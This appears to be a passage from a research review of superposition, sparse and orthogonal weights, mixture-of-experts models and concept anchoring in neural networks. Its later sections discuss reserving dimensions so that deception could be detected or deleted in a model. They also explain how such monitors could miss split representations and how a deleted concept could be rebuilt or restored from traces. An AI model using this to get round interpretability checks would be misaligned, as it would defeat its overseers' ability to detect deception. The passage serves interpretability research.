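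Blocks of 32 probably make little difference because the rows are already nearly orthogonal. In trained models with a block size of 1, the average absolute cosine between rows in groups of 32 was 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Removing this small overlap made the blocks better conditioned, meaning they stretched different directions more equally. The loss still rose, so better conditioning alone is not enough to make a language model learn better.

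Hu and colleagues also tried relaxing the orthogonality constraint by writing each block as SQ, where Q has orthogonal rows and S is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, which can stretch space by different positive amounts along perpendicular directions. Every block with linearly independent rows has this form, so the rows of SQ need not be orthogonal. With blocks of 32, this removed most of the harm, bringing the loss to within 0.001 nats of a block size of 1 at all three model sizes.

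Expressive power was only part of the explanation. How an optimizer moves through the possible weights evidently matters too, because other ways of restoring the same freedom worked less well. A version based on singular values could represent the same matrices but did no better than orthogonal rows with learned lengths.

The one exception to the negative results came from adding the matrices S only to the query and key weights, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. This lowered the loss below that of a block size of 1, by 0.0046 nats in the smallest model but only 0.0011 and then 0.0007 in the larger ones. The gain also shrank with longer training. Even a lasting gain would have been weak evidence for orthogonality, because this version allows rows to overlap.

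The researchers also found no benefit from larger blocks in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the 3.1-billion-parameter models on commonsense questions, accuracy with larger blocks stayed within 0.4 points of accuracy with a block size of 1, which is less than the variation between fine-tuning runs.

### Earlier reports of gains

These findings seem to contradict several papers that report benefits from orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues re-examined five methods. Two of them, POET and Pion, apply orthogonal transformations to a model's weights during training. The released code for both stored AdamW, the standard optimizer used for comparison, in a 16-bit number format. AdamW performed much better when stored in 32 bits. When both methods used 32 bits, POET's advantage after 0.2 billion tokens fell from 0.031 to 0.009 nats. In separate, longer runs, POET was ahead early but 0.019 nats behind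 AdamW after 30 billion tokens. Pion trailed 32-bit AdamW by 0.095 nats in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The clearest comparison comes from StelLA, a fine-tuning method related to LoRA that keeps the columns of two small matrices orthogonal and of length 1. Hu and colleagues added these requirements one at a time when fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. Fixing the lengths raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 2.1 points, and then making the columns orthogonal as well lowered it by 0.09 points.

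The evidence on PSOFT, another fine-tuning method, is weaker. Its orthogonal transformation gave 80.6 percent accuracy, compared with 81.1 percent for a version that only controlled the lengths of rows and 81.0 percent for one with no constraint. But which of the first two was more accurate depended on the learning rate, and PSOFT's transformation is only approximately orthogonal.

The fifth method constrains attention and feedforward weights differently. In Hu and colleagues' models, a version of each constraint raised the loss when applied to the same part of the network as in the original work. Their experiment was not a replication, however, because they used larger models and a different training recipe, and they constrained blocks of 32 rows instead of whole matrices.

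### From orthogonal weights to orthogonal features

A matrix with orthogonal rows can hold overlapping features, as the pentagon shows, and a square orthogonal matrix preserves any overlap in its input. So neither the small loss with blocks of 32 nor the larger loss with bigger blocks shows how much separating features would hurt a model's performance.

The closest connection is in the matrix that carries a feedforward layer's output back to the residual stream. In Hu and colleagues' setup, each row of this matrix is the direction along which one neuron writes, so with blocks of 32, every neuron writes at right angles to the 31 others in its block. If each neuron represented exactly one feature, the features within each block would be orthogonal.

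Even then, most of the overlap could remain. The smallest model has 3,072 such neurons in each of its 24 layers, and all 73,728 write to a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions. At most 1,024 of their directions can be orthogonal to one another, however strictly each layer is constrained. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so several features can share a single neuron's direction.

Hu and colleagues warn that results about one kind of orthogonality do not apply to another. Muon's success with orthogonal updates, for instance, does not mean that orthogonal weights will train well. The same caution holds for other constraints on weights, such as the sparse weights some researchers use to make transformers easier to interpret, and for anchoring, which fixes the directions of a few chosen concepts.

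They also tested only strict constraints, which the weights must satisfy throughout training, not soft penalties. In a 2017 study of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, Vorontsov and colleagues found that soft constraints on the weights worked better than strict ones. Chung and colleagues also used a soft penalty, which helped their networks keep learning new tasks.

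## Can extra width or sparse weights pay for separation?

A wider network has more room to separate its features, so it can use more compute and memory instead of losing accuracy. How much more depends on which part of the network grows. In the earlier example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions held 10,000 features. Giving each feature its own dimension would take 10,000 dimensions, and a matrix connecting two such layers would grow from 1 million weights to 100 million. Adding neurons to a transformer's feedforward layers requires fewer extra weights because the residual stream can keep its width. Ten times as many neurons require only ten times as many weights, but they still write to a residual stream that is too narrow to keep all the features orthogonal.

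Researchers have tried to reduce the cost by setting most weights to zero, or by using only some of the neurons on each input.

### Adding neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions along random directions, then trained a network with one hidden layer to recover them. About eight features were active at a time. To test a neuron, they activated one feature at a time and called the neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9 percent of its total response came from a single feature.

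Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features. Adding more after that barely changed the loss but made more neurons monosemantic. Extra width did not guarantee separation, since networks with 1,024 neurons trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting the neurons' biases at about −1 produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, probably because a negative bias filters out interference.

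Compared with networks without this change, networks with monosemantic neurons had no measurable difference in loss at 16 to 128 neurons, slightly higher loss at 256 to 512, and lower loss when neurons outnumbered features.

The larger drawback was the network's size. Each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 128 neurons to 1,024 raises the number of weights from about 74,000 to 590,000. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save compute by connecting the layers sparsely and at random, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense networks did better for the same compute. The features still overlapped in the 64-dimensional input, because the extra neurons could separate them only after that bottleneck. About 65 neurons stayed highly polysemantic however the network was trained.

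### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, found a way to add neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Suppose a neuron has 32 inputs. They replace it with two neurons, each of which keeps the weights from a different 16 inputs. The second neuron needs its own output weights, so they remove the smallest weights until the total is the same as before. They split neurons in partly trained networks, trained the networks further, and compared them with unsplit networks trained for equally long.

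In one task, a network received 32 true-or-false variables in eight groups of four and had to detect whether all the variables in at least one group were true. A dense network with eight neurons was 78.7 percent accurate. Splitting every neuron in two while keeping each group together raised accuracy to 99.4 percent, and splitting the inputs at random raised it to 88.7 percent. The random split may have achieved only half the gain because it often breaks up groups. With eight neurons split in half, there is about a 43 percent chance that no neuron receives all four variables of a given group.

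On images, random splits did as well as splits based on the network's own weights, perhaps because the method for grouping the inputs did not find the real features. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images that CLIP, a pretrained model, first converted to vectors.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
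| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 |

The gain almost disappears in wide networks, but it also depends on how many classes the network has to distinguish. In a network with 25 neurons, a random split added 0.2 points with 40 classes and 0.9 points with 100.

These results show that interference causes errors that a wider network can avoid, even with the same number of nonzero weights. In the toy autoencoders, overlap beat orthogonality because an orthogonal network of the same width had to drop features. Here the alternative to overlap is adding neurons, and the network whose features share fewer neurons is more accurate.

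Extra neurons might make a network more flexible even if they don't reduce interference, so Kong and colleagues built control networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks. They chose each neuron's inputs independently, so copies of a neuron could share inputs. These control networks generally did worse than the split ones, and at large expansion factors they did worse than the dense ones. The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the control could also lose some input connections altogether.

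The researchers also found that accuracy rose most where the neurons' weight vectors became least similar. That is weaker evidence, because two neurons that share no inputs automatically have orthogonal weight vectors.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with far sparser weights on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

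Sparse weights encourage orthogonality without requiring it. If each neuron writes to only 4 of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates, chosen at random, about 99 percent of pairs of neurons share no coordinate, so their output directions are exactly orthogonal. In a dense model, nearly every pair of directions overlaps a little. But even with sparse weights, at most 2,048 directions can all be orthogonal to one another, and a neuron can still respond to several features.

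To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. They then counted the connections in this circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss on its training data.

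The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. Another circuit finds how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. This averaging suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, which it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

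Whether sparsity raises the loss depends on what is held fixed. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed, widening the model makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A wider model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights, and fewer of them per neuron.

The improvement with width has not yet led to large interpretable models. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. Even the models with good circuits spread some concepts over several polysemantic neurons.

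Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. GPUs get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and these units are hard to use when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, they can do about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip. Training needs further compute because the gradients and the optimizer's running averages remain dense. GPUs do support a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, which Kong and colleagues found worked about as well as random splitting. But this pattern can at most double the speed of the arithmetic, which is a small gain when 999 weights in 1,000 are zero.

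Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to become somewhat more efficient, but think they are unlikely ever to match dense ones. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, so they suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In early tests, they changed one activation in the sparse model, mapped the change to the dense model, and shifted its prediction in the intended direction. The dense model would stay efficient, but its own features would still overlap.

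### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three English-language tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of them, but on the third the advantage was smaller and some sparse models had none.

Drori also found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't really use. In one test, the circuit had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, using about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In another test, one model answered 81 percent of a new kind of prompt correctly, but many circuits extracted from it failed on almost all of those prompts.

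These tests replaced removed activations with zeros instead of averages, which made circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search method, not in sparse training. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on a similar search, so it may not accurately measure how much easier the whole model is to understand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speech". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted the weight as interpretable if this reliably recovered at least 75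 percent of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. A rule could apply to at most half of the text.

| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

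In the fairest comparison, between the two models trained on stories, sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to be interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss were interpretable. Most nonzero weights still had no short rule that passed the test. The study covered only feedforward layers.

### Wide layers with few active neurons

Another way to separate features is to limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories. The feedforward layers had M times as many neurons as the residual stream's 256 dimensions, and only the K most active neurons could stay on for each token. The loss closely followed

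loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide removes the increase.

The researchers tested interpretability by using descriptions of the neurons to predict their activity on new text, as in the earlier experiments on SAE latents.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the predictions |
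|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so width alone did little here. Dense language models don't seem to learn to use extra neurons to separate features unless something else encourages it. Similarly, the outcome in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues depended on learning rates and biases.

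The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. It has to calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons before it can select the eight to use. Even if it skips the outputs of the rest, its feedforward layers do about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's.

The researchers then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, many of them unrelated. One dense neuron combined signals related to body parts, verbs and expressions of time. This supports the idea that polysemantic neurons can result from fitting a wide, sparse computation into fewer neurons.

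### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feedforward layers into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts and the model skips the others. This saves most of the arithmetic, unlike in a layer that must compute all its neurons before choosing among them.

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. Superposition uses neurons whose computation would otherwise be wasted, and a model that skips unneeded experts has fewer such neurons.

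*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction with toy autoencoders for 100 features. One had a single layer with 20 dimensions, while the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, and the number approached one. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other.

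At equal total size, however, the dense network's loss was lower by roughly 0.03 to 0.08 because it used superposition to store more features. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models might become interpretable without losing performance. Their comparison doesn't establish this, but it also favors the dense network, which used all 20 dimensions on every input while the mixture-of-experts models used only four or five.

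*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the effect in 12 real language models. The researchers trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, using between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron works nearly as well as 64, the model probably uses that neuron mostly for that concept. One-neuron classifiers did much better on experts than on dense models that use the same number of parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts.

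OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, also did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. The method may exaggerate the difference, though, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also used the best expert for each concept, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to succeed.

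The prediction therefore has some support for neurons, but neither study shows that features become more orthogonal in the residual stream, which all of a transformer's experts share.

### Experts as features

Some designs use far more experts and make each one smaller, so that each might correspond to one feature, like a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Chaudhari and colleagues cite Monet and MoE-X. Monet greatly increases the number of experts so that people can edit a model's abilities by switching experts on or off, while MoE-X uses wide experts with sparse activations.

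*Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a design based partly on Monet, describes models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. Groups of experts specialized in subjects such as code and biomedical text without being assigned them. The report acknowledges that it hasn't shown that individual experts are monosemantic, that their apparent roles explain the model's behavior, or that the design can compete at a larger scale.

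A reader's comment on the report explains how overlap could return. If activating expert A alone means "dog" and activating expert B alone means "cat", activating both could mean "bird". Training rewards such codes because they store more concepts in the same number of experts. The developer proposed checking whether experts are active together more often than chance predicts. But that test would also flag "December" and "Christmas", which often occur together even if each has its own expert.

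### What each comparison holds fixed

These studies seem to disagree about whether separation helps or hurts performance mainly because they hold different things equal.

| Study | Held equal | What changed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Number of features | More neurons, weights and arithmetic | Better until neurons outnumber features |
| Kong and colleagues | Nonzero weights | More neurons | Better, mostly in narrow networks |
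| Gao and colleagues | All weights, including zeros | Fewer nonzero weights | Worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Nonzero weights | Wider model | Better |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Loss | Eight times as many neurons, few active | Equal by design |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Total parameters | More experts, less arithmetic per input | Worse |
| Herbst and colleagues | Parameters used per token | More total parameters | Not compared |

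Having few nonzero weights saves little compute if the hardware still has to multiply the zeros, so sparse weights can look efficient in the comparison by Kong and colleagues and yet require a hundred times more compute in a language model. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem because each expert is a dense network that a GPU can run quickly. Developers already use these models for efficiency, so any separation they provide requires no extra arithmetic. They do need more memory, since OLMoE stores about seven times as many parameters as it uses on any one token.

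## Is it cheaper to separate only a few chosen concepts?

Someone who wants to detect or delete deception in a model would only need to reserve k of a layer's m dimensions for a few chosen concepts, and could let all other features overlap in the remaining m − k.

### The price of a reserved dimension

In the earlier example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions holds 10,000 equally important features, of which 20 are active at a time. The table shows what happens if some of these features each get a dimension to themselves, under the same approximations as before. A mistake is either missing an active feature or reporting an inactive one as active.

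| Reserved dimensions | Typical interference among the other features | Mistakes per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.19 | 8 |
| 1,000 | No room for other features | 18 |

Reserving ten dimensions makes almost no difference, because the other features only go from 10 per dimension to 10.1. Reserving 500 raises that to 19 per dimension, and mistakes become common.

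A narrow layer has fewer dimensions to spare. In the pentagon, reserving one of the two dimensions for feature 1 would leave the other four features a single line, which has room for only two of them, pointing in opposite directions.

Fraser and Wielopolski make an informal version of this argument in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. Researchers have found millions of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only a small share of them concern safety. Fixing the positions of a few should therefore not interfere with the model's general learning. The argument assumes that each concept needs only a few dimensions and that no other feature needs those dimensions.

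### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes an early method for giving chosen concepts their own axes, which also constrained the rest of the layer. The method replaces one batch normalization layer of an image classifier with a module that whitens the activations and then rotates them.

Because white activations stay white under any rotation, the module can choose whichever rotation best fits the concepts. It looks for orthogonal directions q₁, …, q_k that maximize

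Σⱼ (average of ⟨qⱼ, z⟩ over example images of concept j),

where z is the whitened activation vector. These directions become the first k axes, so the j-th coordinate tends to be high for images of concept j. Training alternates between the two goals. The network learns its usual task with the rotation fixed, and after every 20 batches the rotation takes a step with the network fixed. The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one.

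Chen and colleagues tested the module on networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The concepts were objects such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", with cropped photographs as examples. They started from trained networks, inserted the module and trained for one more pass through the data. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over different layers and random sets of three concepts.

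| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. Only the modified networks had an extra pass through the data, which may hide a small loss in accuracy. Still, whitening inside a network that can adapt to it did little harm here, unlike whitening the input images.

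The module also separated the concepts. In a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the average cosine between activations for images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Training coordinates to classify the concepts, without whitening, left the average at about 0.74.

The module whitens the whole layer to align a few axes, so these results don't test the argument for reserving dimensions. It also doesn't reserve those axes, since other features can still overlap with them, as they do in the pentagon. Chen and colleagues accept that decorrelating everything may be too strict when concepts often occur together, as "airplane" and "sky" do. They suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts and keeping only the groups orthogonal to each other.

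The name of an axis can also be misleading. In the second layer of ResNet18, the "airplane" axis responded to white or gray objects on blue backgrounds. A random airplane image scored higher on it than a random image of another object 82 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent in the sixteenth layer. A monitor placed in an early layer may therefore detect simple features that often accompany its concept, rather than the concept itself.

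### Sparse concept anchoring

Sparse concept anchoring constrains less of the layer. Fraser and Wielopolski scale every activation vector z to length 1 and add some of the following terms, each with its own weight, to the ordinary loss.

| Term | Formula | Examples affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average of ⟨z, z′⟩¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples | All | Pushes nearly identical activations apart |
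| Anchor | 1 − ⟨z, v⟩ | Labeled | Pulls activations towards a chosen direction v |
| Subspace | Sum of zᵢ² outside the chosen dimensions | Labeled | Pulls activations into those dimensions |
| Repulsion from dimensions | Sum of zᵢ² inside the reserved dimensions | All | Clears those dimensions |
| Repulsion from a direction | max(0, ⟨z, u⟩) | All | Pushes activations away from direction u |

The separation term barely affects ordinary overlap because it raises each pair's cosine to the 100th power. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum being averaged, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.00003.

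Autoencoders were trained to reproduce colors, each given as amounts of red, green and blue, through a layer with four or five dimensions. Red was anchored to the first dimension. Pure red was labeled as red 8 percent of the time and similar colors less often, so each network received about 83 labels in 96,064 training examples.

After training, they tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the part of an activation that points towards red and leaves the weights unchanged. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights into and out of the first dimension. The table shows how much each method raised the mean squared error, which was 0.00 for both colors beforehand. Replacing red with a random color would give an error of about 0.33.

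| Training | Suppression: red | Suppression: cyan | Deletion: red | Deletion: cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Attraction and repulsion | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

With attraction alone, deleting red also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had apparently placed it at the other end of the same dimension, much as toy models store two features in opposite directions. Deletion removes both ends of the dimension, but suppression acts only on activations that point towards red, so it spared cyan. Adding the repulsion terms protected cyan from deletion by emptying the dimension early in training, before the anchor term pulled red into it.

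Reserving a dimension did no visible harm, but this network had one to spare. A color has three degrees of freedom, and so does a vector of length 1 in four dimensions. The network with repulsion had five dimensions, so it could reserve one for red and represent every other color in the remaining four. The experiment shows that anchoring can work, but not how much harm it does when dimensions are scarce.

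Anchoring was also hard to train reliably. The errors in the table come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. In a good run, a color's error after deletion depends closely on how similar it is to red. Similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in error in the best run with repulsion, but 86 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed loss weights that worked, so they had to vary the weights during training.

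### A test in a transformer

Fraser has since moved on to transformers, in a project described in *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring* on the research funding site Manifund. By September 2026, Fraser had anchored red in a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". The transformer has a 64-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 216 colors. About 0.12 percent of the training lines were labeled as containing red, without its position in the equation. The share of exactly correct answers stayed within 0.02 of an unanchored transformer's.

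As in the autoencoders, attraction alone wasn't enough, because it pulled the other colors towards the anchor along with red. Repulsion restored the separation. The labels didn't identify the red word, so the anchor term at first pulled on every position in the equation, including the plus and equals signs. Fraser replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum, which acts mainly on the position already closest to the anchor. The pull then settled on the red word without a label marking its position.

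Part of the training schedule was unnecessary. The anchor term could keep a constant weight, and half as much training was enough. But the repulsion had to change over time. When it was constant, with the same total strength, the gradual scale from red to less red colors disappeared.

Attention and residual connections therefore did not stop the network from placing a concept where Fraser wanted it. The evidence on whether this reduces accuracy is weaker. Colors need only three of the 64 dimensions, so the network again had plenty of room, and a small drop in accuracy could go unnoticed within the limit of two wrong answers in a hundred. Fraser also looked for the strength at which anchoring starts to reduce accuracy and kept the main experiments well below it.

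Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in the transformer, but planned to test whether suppression can stop a model from completing equations while leaving it able to judge whether a completed equation is true. Such a model would be a small-scale version of one that can recognize deception but not produce it.

### From red to deception

In the autoencoder, each activation represents a single color, so a red example can sit exactly at the anchor. A language model's activations hold many features at once. If 20 orthogonal features are active with equal strength, the activation's cosine with each is 1/√20, or 0.22. An anchor term that pushes one of these cosines towards 1 also shrinks the other 19 features, such as the sentence's topic. The term therefore has to be weak or apply to only part of the activation.

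A model may also represent the same concept in several places. Before the anchoring experiments, Fraser trained a transformer on colors written either as names or as codes such as "#f00", but never both in one equation. Fraser reported on Manifund that the model represented the same colors differently in the two notations. The representations stayed separate even in a version that learned to mix names with codes. If the labels covered only the names, anchoring "red" might not move the representation of "#f00". Deception could be split in a similar way, with one representation for lying to a user and another for writing a misleading comment in code.

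Fraser considers such splitting a serious weakness of searching for concepts after training, because a search can miss some of the copies. Anchoring avoids the problem only if the labels cover every form of the concept. Repulsion makes gaps in the labels more harmful because it acts on all examples, including unlabeled ones that contain the concept. This was harmless with colors because the missing labels were random, so unlabeled reds looked just like labeled ones. If labelers consistently missed subtle lies in text, training would pull obvious lies into the reserved dimension and push subtle ones out of it.

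Whether a sentence is deceptive also depends on context, since the same words can be a lie, a joke or a line in a novel. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may need a larger share of labeled examples than colors did, and that anchoring many concepts at once may make training difficult. Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research group Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, was wary of going straight to a concept as abstract as "deception". Fraser now plans to start with sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model.

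A concept that needs several dimensions can still be separated. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colors to two dimensions and then deleted both. The network could no longer reproduce vivid colors but still reproduced black, gray and white. Even ten dimensions would be a small fraction of a wide layer, so finding room for a concept is easier than deciding what belongs in its dimensions.

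### Moral, grammatical and economic "good"

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that many language models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each, with increasingly many grammatical errors. In a second set, they varied the price of an irrelevant object in the scene, such as a watch. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

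The table shows how strongly four models' ratings correlated with the correct standard and with people's moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
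| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10. Moral content affected the models' grammar ratings, but grammar and price had almost no effect on their moral ratings. Large closed models did not show this confusion in their answers.

Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause inside three open models. They found a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for immoral actions from the average for moral ones. While a model rated grammar or price, they reversed the part of its activations along this direction, one layer at a time. Removing that part had not given reliable results. At the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. The overlap was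 harmful in this case, so keeping the concepts apart might have made the model more accurate.

The same intervention shows that morality itself would be hard to remove. Reversing the direction in the middle layers lowered the correlation with human ratings on a separate set of moral scenarios only from 0.92 to 0.68. The model evidently kept much of the moral information along other directions or in other layers.

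Cho and colleagues argue that the confusion doesn't come from a lack of dimensions, because it was unrelated to a model's size or width. This is weak evidence, since wider models may also store more features and so be just as crowded. They suggest instead that models share one representation among all these things because text uses "good" for all of them. The overlap was already present in models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

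A shared representation would make it unclear what to anchor. Suppose "morally good" consists of a general "good" and a specifically moral part. Labels on moral actions would pull both parts towards the anchor, so deleting the reserved dimension would also affect judgments of grammar. To reserve the dimension for the moral part alone, the labeled examples would have to vary morality independently of other kinds of quality, as these 68 test sentences do, and that is much harder to arrange in a language model's training data.

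### What remains outside the reserved space

Even a perfectly reserved dimension doesn't hold all of the model's information about its concept. Suppose a concept has a correlation of 0.4 with each of four other features, which are uncorrelated with one another. After someone deletes the concept's dimension, a linear readout of those four features can still recover 4 × 0.4², or 64 percent, of the concept's variance. Later layers could then rebuild the concept, even if all five directions are orthogonal. A network might also bypass the anchor through its residual connections, or keep part of the concept in small activations that nobody inspects, as the SoLU models may have done.

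Deleting a concept may leave traces. In the color experiments, the encoder could produce unusually short activation vectors for red before scaling them to length 1. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that someone could use such traces to discover what was removed and perhaps restore it.

Important features can also lie outside the chosen set because nobody thought to include them. Chen and colleagues used concept whitening in a network that detects malignant skin lesions, with axes for the patient's age and the lesion's size. But the most important of the layer's 512 axes was a different one, which seemed to respond to the lesion's border, a feature doctors also use to recognize melanoma.

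A much larger set of concepts doesn't remove this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, it splits each activation vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. Each part's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly. The three parts always add up to h, so information that fits none of the named concepts can still reach the output through u and ε. This may help explain why the design reduced performance so little. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

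During training, Guide Labs randomly removed ε so that the model would rely on it less. In larger models, more of the prediction went through concepts. But the split applies only after the last layer, so the layers before it can still combine named and unnamed concepts in any way that training favors.
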